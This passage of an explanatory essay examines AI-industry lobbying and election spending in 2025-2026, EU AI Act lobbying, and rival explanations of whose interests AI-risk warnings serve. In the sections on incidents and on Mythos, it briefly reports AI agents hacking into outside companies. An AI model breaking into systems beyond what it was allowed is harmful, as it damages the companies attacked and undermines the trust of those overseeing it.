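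The advertisements often focused on issues other than AI regulation. An early one against Bores did attack his law, saying such acts would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Later ones attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the federal immigration agency. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir. In Kansas, an industry-aligned group promoted AI but warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". If an advertisement about immigration defeats an advocate of AI rules, the result is little evidence of what voters think of those rules.

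### The November results and misleading win rates

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn money into victories. Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. It spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of that spending range from $3.2 million in FEC records to $4.8 million in the press.

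Public First supported candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Public First backed the Republican and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won. A candidate's party therefore predicted the results better than AI money did, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which campaign against candidates they consider too close to the AI industry, had the most impressive record of the election, going "11 for 11" against their targets. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 defeats involved ten people, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

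A group can also improve its win rate by choosing easy races. The writer Molly White worked this out for Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied. Its spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. On her count:

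win rate = (74/92 × 100%) + (10/18 × 18/92) ≈ 80% + 11% = 91%

About 80 of the 91 points came from races that the money was unlikely to affect. The result is much worse when measured in dollars instead of races, because about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates. It spent $58.6 million on the three competitive general-election races it lost, including its attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

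Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Spending in safe seats is a sensible way to buy access, even though it is wasted if the goal is to elect allies. A member who was going to win anyway may still take a call from a group that helped, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors get meetings.

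Early reports that "AI" lost the election need the same care. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) groups crypto with both AI camps, and counts among the industry's losses an Alabama Republican whom Public First had supported. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those votes are good evidence of hostility to data centres, but they don't show much about what voters thought of either network.

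### Whether the larger spender won in Sacramento and Albany

In a 2009 study of 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found that the balance of resources explained very little about which side won. The existing policy usually survived, whoever was defending it. Money may still matter a great deal on a particular bill, and opponents of a new law have an advantage because they need to stop it only once.

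Opponents of SB 1047 stopped it at the last stage. By August 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked Governor Newsom to veto it. The companies had far more money than the bill's sponsors. The Assembly still passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, but Newsom vetoed it in September.

Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 even without the lobbying against it. In May 2024, before most of the campaign, he had publicly warned against over-regulating the industry. He also wanted to keep AI companies in California, a goal he could have had without being lobbied. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53 over the objections of several trade groups, so the opponents had gained a year's delay and a milder law.

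New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by even larger margins, 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. Trade groups then lobbied Governor Hochul, and *The Verge* reported that an alliance of technology companies and universities had spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on online advertisements against the bill. In November, while Hochul was still considering the bill, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. She signed the act in December on condition that legislators soften it.

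The industry got part of what it wanted, but its lobbying was one of three pressures that came at almost the same time. California had just passed a milder law that New York could follow, and little more than a week before Hochul signed, President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. The attack on Bores is the least likely cause of the changes, because he was not the one deciding. It might have worried other legislators, but they had already voted.

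### Federal attempts to override state laws

The large companies' lobbying failed most clearly on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. The four companies spent almost $16 million on lobbying of all kinds in the following quarter, according to figures in Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Anthropic, which more than doubled its lobbying spending that spring to $910,000, worked on the bill's AI provisions, and Amodei argued publicly against the moratorium.

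Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money so that it would fit the rules for budget bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Anthropic can't take much credit for this, because forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, as had child-safety groups and populists such as Steve Bannon. The governors were defending their states' powers and would probably have done so without hearing any claim about catastrophic AI.

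Leading the Future launched the following month. The timing suggests its donors had decided that lobbying the existing Congress was not enough, though they may have been planning the network before the vote.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time as part of the annual defence bill, but failed. Trump then signed his order on 11 December. The order directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered burdensome, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the effect depended on the courts and on whether the threats deterred states. They evidently didn't deter Illinois, which passed its audit law the following year.

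In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many state rules. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that by July donors were spending on the midterms partly to influence the AI bills Congress was developing. California's law was still in force at the election, and New York and Illinois were preparing to apply theirs in January. Leading the Future told Axios that any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, which means support from both parties. The Democratic victory makes it even harder to override state laws without adding new federal safety rules.

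Supporters of federal rules haven't succeeded either. Members had introduced at least 99 AI bills in that Congress, about half aimed at reducing harms, and none had become a general law on frontier models. A company that wants no federal regulation has so far got what it wanted. It is difficult to say how much its spending contributed to this, because most bills fail even when nobody lobbies against them.

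### Lobbying on the EU AI Act and its code of practice

The digital industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying the European Union, according to a 2025 count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate influence. Meta alone spends €10 million. Companies declare these figures in a public register, and they cover all digital policy, so they don't isolate spending on the AI Act.

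In June 2023 *TIME* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before, arguing that its general-purpose systems were not "high-risk" in themselves. The version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament approved did not automatically treat them as high-risk, although earlier drafts had suggested doing so. This match supports the claim that lobbying influenced the text, but Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, so it is unclear how much of that influence was OpenAI's. On the other side, the Future of Life Institute had pressed since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems at all.

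In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, three of the EU's largest members, proposed that developers of the largest models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The French start-up Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it. The final agreement in December still imposed binding duties on the most powerful models, though Mistral may have helped to soften them.

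The Act left the details to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from almost 1,000 participants. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers got separate workshops with the chairs and civil-society groups did not. Meta still refused to sign the finished code in July 2025, saying it went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it.

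That month the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone major parts of the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months in most cases. It left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August. The companies thus won a proposed delay mainly for rules about present harms such as discrimination, while the rules about catastrophic risk stayed on schedule.

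## Rival explanations of whose interests the warnings serve

People in these fights over bills and elections often accuse their opponents of serving somebody's interests. Some critics think AI companies warn about their products to advertise them, and others think companies dismiss the warnings to avoid rules. Officials in the Trump administration blame a network of rich donors. Many of the people who give the warnings say they do so because AI kept getting more capable and began to cause serious incidents.

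### Warnings as advertising

A chief executive who says his product could kill everybody also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk about extinction are telling investors that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented sums. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes the same argument in a business magazine. Bristow and colleagues add that the talk helps companies recruit, because the work sounds important, and helps news organisations, because frightening stories attract readers. On this view, an academic with no connection to a company can promote its interests unintentionally.

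The companies' timing has encouraged this suspicion. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026, within two weeks, each company called for a global slowdown in frontier AI, released a new flagship model and filed to go public. Companies would behave this way if their warnings were a sales pitch, but also if they sincerely wanted everyone to slow down and refused to do so alone.

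People made the same charge against Elon Musk years earlier because he warned about AI while developing it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers that Musk had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anybody made the accusation. This defence is weak because the date of the accusation is irrelevant. To rule out a commercial motive, the donation would have to predate Musk's commercial interest in AI.

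### David Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

The second part of the advertising explanation is that companies use fear to obtain rules that hurt their rivals. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Clark found the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

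A week later Dario Amodei published a reply that called for "policy over politics" and listed Anthropic's work with the administration (Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025)). His best argument was that California's SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

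SB 53 places some duties on smaller frontier developers, but its revenue test still counts against Sacks's charge. A better version of the charge would be that the law requires little new work from Anthropic, which had already published a safety framework, and more from large rivals that had been less careful.

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic against Sacks, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Hoffman is a venture capitalist too, so having money in technology companies evidently doesn't determine which side a person takes.

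Some of Anthropic's later proposals fit the charge better. When other companies signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Amodei denied wanting to ban them. Capital Brief reports that he asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and for a crackdown on distillation, the use of one company's model to train another. Mandatory tests would bind Anthropic too, but a crackdown on distillation, whatever its effect on safety, would mostly protect companies with leading models from cheaper imitators.

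In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI rules, also questioned Anthropic's motives. He objected to draft legislation that the company had secretly circulated to American lawmakers and that had since leaked. Amodei answered that the company's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which responsible developers raise the standard for everyone, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Drafting a bill is ordinary lobbying, and ControlAI's lawyers had drafted one too. The secrecy is a fairer complaint, because people can't respond to a proposal they haven't seen.

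### Lee Vinsel's charge against critics

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. A critic who warns that an app controls people's minds, for example, accepts the app maker's claim that it can. Sincere, unpaid critics can do this too, so a critic can't refute Vinsel's charge by disclosing who funds them.

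*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to products that can't do what their sellers promise, such as software sold as able to read emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which would require such software to work very well. Campaigners for a ban then shifted the act's focus to the harm the software was already causing. Someone can lose a job because the software makes a mistake, and a law written only to prevent mass manipulation might not help that person.

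The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna broaden the charge. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes a passage from their book in which they call doomers and boosters two sides of the same coin, because both believe that the development of autonomous, powerful AI is inevitable. This describes some executives well, but not MIRI or ControlAI, which campaign to stop superintelligence and would have no reason to if they thought it inevitable.

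The charge of criti-hype, that critics repeat a salesman's exaggerations, is a strong objection when the technology doesn't work. It was more persuasive against warnings about AI in 2021 than it is now, because AI agents have since broken into outside companies, and describing what they did isn't exaggeration. The objection still applies to anyone who predicts the end of humanity from a real break-in without explaining how one could lead to the other.

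*Deconstructing AI Hype* (Green, 2026) deliberately sets aside whether the claims are accurate. Green argues that hype is harmful because it helps the industry concentrate power and takes decisions about AI away from the public, and that teaching people how AI works won't prevent this. He recommends attacking the legitimacy of those who spread the hype and organising against them. His approach is useful for studying who gains from a claim, but it is a risky guide to policy, because a government that considered only who gained from a warning could ignore a correct one.

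### Dismissals as protection from rules

A company that expects to lose money from regulation benefits when voters think the warnings are silly. Ridicule also takes less effort than lobbying, because one joke about killer robots works against every bill, while a lobbyist has to argue against each bill separately. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation, has a non-profit arm called Build American AI. In May 2026, the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) drew attention to a *WIRED* investigation by Taylor Lorenz, which found that Build American AI had used outside firms to seek out left-of-centre influencers on TikTok and Instagram. The viewers were largely women interested in lifestyle and family, and the advertisements did not disclose who had paid for them.

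Government officials, like companies, can benefit from dismissing the warnings. Forlini writes that the Trump administration fears losing ground to China and worries that any slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies have pushed up. An official with those fears might call the warnings nonsense without being lobbied.

### A network of donors

Sacks later called his opponents the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The best version of this explanation, which doesn't accuse anyone of lying, is that a few donors pay for the research, the fellowships, the campaigns and some of the journalism, and that the people they fund cite one another. A senator then hears the same opinion from five sources and takes it for a consensus.

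Humans First, a conservative campaign against AI companies, is good evidence for this explanation. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that one of its founders, the writer Joe Allen, met two leaders of the Center for AI Safety in 2025, and that they began to discuss creating the campaign that summer. Allen thought their warnings were exaggerated but compelling enough to build a movement on. Amy Kremer, a conservative organiser involved in the campaign, later said it had been a great idea in theory but that the left and right worked too differently.

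The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* adds that "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy, where "its" could mean either the campaign or the centre. Open Philanthropy did give the centre millions. So a campaign that looked home-grown had begun with staff from a well-funded non-profit. But Allen had already published a book attacking the ambition to merge humans with machines, so he can't have got his distrust of the technology from the centre.

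A donor network explains less about the warnings if its members disagree. Fortune (2025) observed that some groups aligned with effective altruism advocate heavy regulation or pauses, while others fund technical research at the AI companies. Critics also disagree about whom the network serves. Sacks thinks it burdens American companies. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues from the left that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power.

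Safety advocates have made this suspicion worse by hiding some of their own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that Leading the Future discloses all its donors, while its main opponents pass money through a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Build American AI, which is on Leading the Future's side, almost certainly has undisclosed donors too.

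### AI progress and incidents

The remaining explanation is that people became worried because of what AI systems did. The best evidence comes from officials who had mocked the warnings. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations". Less than a year later the same institute was due to review new models, and the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to search for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the mood as something like "a mild panic".

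Effective altruists didn't fund these officials, and admitting the danger was embarrassing for them. They accepted that AI could attack computer networks after a demonstration of hacking evidently persuaded them where years of reports had not. But in September their president still called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. An incident can therefore make one AI-risk claim credible without making a larger one more credible.

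Axios reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI joined Amodei that month in calling for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies. All four had products to sell, so their statements are weaker evidence for this explanation than the change among Trump's officials.

### The backlash of September 2026

The administration's attacks began within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. On social media he compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, an under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI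 safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

The following week a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. Axios obtained it and reported that a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House had written it. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The mention of shrimp referred to some members' interest in animal welfare. He named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the network. He included Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, who had once led Open Philanthropy, under the label "the Anthropic knot".

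The memo's account of Amodei mixes facts with exaggeration. Anthropic's early staff and funders had close ties to effective altruism. But two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started the movement in 2009, and both Amodeis have said they don't belong to it. They had a motive to say so, since the association had become a political liability. The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without connecting them directly to Amodei, and none of these subjects affects whether an AI system could escape control.

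The movement is a convenient political target. About 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, and it is mostly male, white, young and highly educated. She suggests that the attacks were a way to discredit public anxiety before it led to legislation. If so, they didn't obviously work. A *Politico* poll that month found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, though a single poll can't show how the attacks affected that number.

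### Who amplified the criticism

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, written for Model Republic, Johnston (2026) investigated whether the criticism was spontaneous. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising the evaluator METR. All nine existed before Coxon resigned and rose sharply afterwards.

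Many of the most active accounts belonged to parties with an interest in the outcome, including the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. But Johnston found that critics with no known ties to the industry also posted heavily, including a few on the left who think the fears are hype.

This is good evidence that interested parties amplified the criticism. It is weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign, because people reacting independently to the same news also post at the same time. Johnston selected accounts promoting the backlash, so his sample can't show what share of all critics had industry ties. He could have drawn random samples of critical posts and of posts supporting Coxon, then checked each author's ties. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI, and concludes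 that the accusation of running an influence campaign fits both sides.

Johnston also has a stake in the debate. He founded and runs The Midas Project, a small non-profit that campaigns against AI companies. In an early exchange on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund, he reported about $50,000 in the bank and some pending grants. He has also written on the Effective Altruism Forum about ranking his own organisation first in a vote among charities there. He therefore belongs to the circle that the backlash was attacking. Readers can still check his count against the public posts, unlike the claims of an anonymous source in a memo.

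### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A year earlier, in 2025, OpenAI had used the courts to try to find out who was behind its critics. Musk was suing the company over its plan to change its non-profit structure, and OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas demanding documents to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project and Calvin's group, then called Encode. Johnston said the lawyers wanted a record of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. The Future of Life Institute, which once received $10 million from Musk, later interviewed Johnston about the subpoena on its podcast.

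OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had supported Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding. Funding is a legitimate question in a lawsuit, since a rival who secretly pays a company's critics would have a strong motive to exaggerate. Johnston and Calvin both said Musk did not fund them. Calvin also said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's case. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great".

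Whatever OpenAI intended, the demands burdened the non-profits much more than the company. An organisation with $50,000 in the bank could end up spending all of it on lawyers. Other small groups might then decide they couldn't afford to criticise a large company, even if they had nothing to hide.

### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. The centre said that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it had presented self-improvement to investors as an advantage (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic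 Statement targets Anthropic*).

Members of every camp signed the text. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, signed alongside Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas behind effective altruism, joined Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Johnston and the psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic about AI takeover, also signed.

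The wording made this coalition easier to form. The signatories complained that Anthropic had "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which Verdon could read as too much regulation and Soares as too little. The text also made no specific demand of any government. The centre's separate announcement accused the company of weakening safety bills, almost the opposite of what Sacks had alleged. The signatories with commercial reasons to sign included a co-founder of Musk's xAI and a co-founder of Hugging Face, which promotes open models.

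The statement counts against the theory that donors fund warnings to protect Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, signed it, although Resolution depends on a large grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic. The centre that organised it had also taken money from Open Philanthropy. Investors seem not to have minded the accusation. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

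### Predictions that could fail

The four explanations can all be partly true. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes a writer who lists entrepreneurs with products to sell, researchers with departments to fund, and "zealots" as beneficiaries of the same hype. A real incident could likewise alarm the public, help a company sell its product and give a donor a reason to spend more. But each implies something that might turn out to be false.

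| Explanation | Prediction | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise AI products | Companies back rules that burden rivals, and people with nothing to sell are less worried | Mostly fails. State laws that Anthropic backed spare small companies, and Geoffrey Hinton and MIRI sell no AI products |
| Dismissals protect companies from rules | Opponents of rules pay for dismissals, and people without a financial stake seldom dismiss the warnings | First part holds. Second fails, because Bender and other critics dismiss extinction but want strict rules |
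| Donors produce the alarm | Experts without safety funding don't share it | Fails for opinions, but holds for some organisations, such as Humans First |
| AI progress made the warnings credible | Concern rises after incidents, even among people with reasons to deny it, and fades if progress stalls | First part holds for hacking in 2026. AI hasn't stalled for long enough to test the second |

The advertising explanation is weakest in the case of Mythos. Advertising is meant to increase sales, but Anthropic's description of the model's hacking abilities led the government to make the company withdraw it from sale for 19 days. The explanation still accounts for some things, such as why a company might talk more readily about superintelligence than about copyright.

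The AI Impacts surveys are the best test of the donor explanation. Most of the machine-learning researchers who answered were not part of the AI safety community, yet more than a third of respondents in 2023 took the risk of extinction or something comparably bad seriously. Those researchers may have read arguments that donors paid to publicise, so the surveys don't rule out donor influence, but they do show that concern extends well beyond the people donors fund. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX in November 2022 is a weaker test. A major donor disappeared and warnings increased within months, but ChatGPT came out the same month and Open Philanthropy kept spending, so we can't tell what would have happened if the money alone had stopped.

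### Why a claim's funding does not settle its truth

Judging a claim true or false only by its source is the genetic fallacy. A tobacco company could pay for a correct chemistry paper. Likewise, if Coefficient Giving stopped all its grants tomorrow, AI systems would be as dangerous as they are today.

Funding is still fair evidence about which people and subjects get attention. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers are worried about extinction, and a donor supports 15 of them and five of the other 80. Three-quarters of the funded researchers are then worried, compared with a fifth of the whole field, although nobody has changed their mind or written anything false. A legislator who meets only the funded researchers will overestimate how many experts are worried. If a chipmaker chose whom to fund, the legislator would underestimate it.

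Funding also affects how much we should learn from hearing a warning. In the language of probability:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance she would warn if the claim is true ÷ chance she would warn if it is false)

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true. If an independent expert would warn 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, her warning should raise his estimate to about 31%. If a funded expert would warn 90% of the time when it is true and 75% of the time when it is false, her warning should raise his estimate from 10% to only about 12%. If the funded expert would give the same warning either way, his estimate should stay at 10%. It shouldn't fall below 10% just because she was paid, since an uninformative warning isn't evidence against the danger.

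This is also why a statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence. Trump's officials had strong reasons to ignore Mythos, so their alarm was informative. Similarly, Irving's signature is better evidence of Anthropic's reputation among safety researchers than a competitor's is.

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor proposed a related rule, that true and false beliefs need the same types of explanation. People usually break this "symmetry" rule in their own favour. Someone who accepts the warnings says that evidence convinced the worried and money convinced the sceptics, while someone who rejects them says the reverse. Under Bloor's rule, both would ask the same questions about everyone, including what evidence they saw, who paid them, whom they worked with and what they stood to lose.

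The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that people sometimes believe things for good reasons, and that a sociologist who treats all beliefs alike will miss this. That is a reasonable worry about studies that consider only money and careers, but Bloor allowed experience to be a cause of belief. Under his rule, someone who thinks the warnings are true still has to explain why Bender, whom no AI company pays to say so, calls them hype, and someone who thinks they are false has to explain why Hinton left Google to give them. The rule doesn't require treating the warnings and the dismissals as equally likely to be correct.
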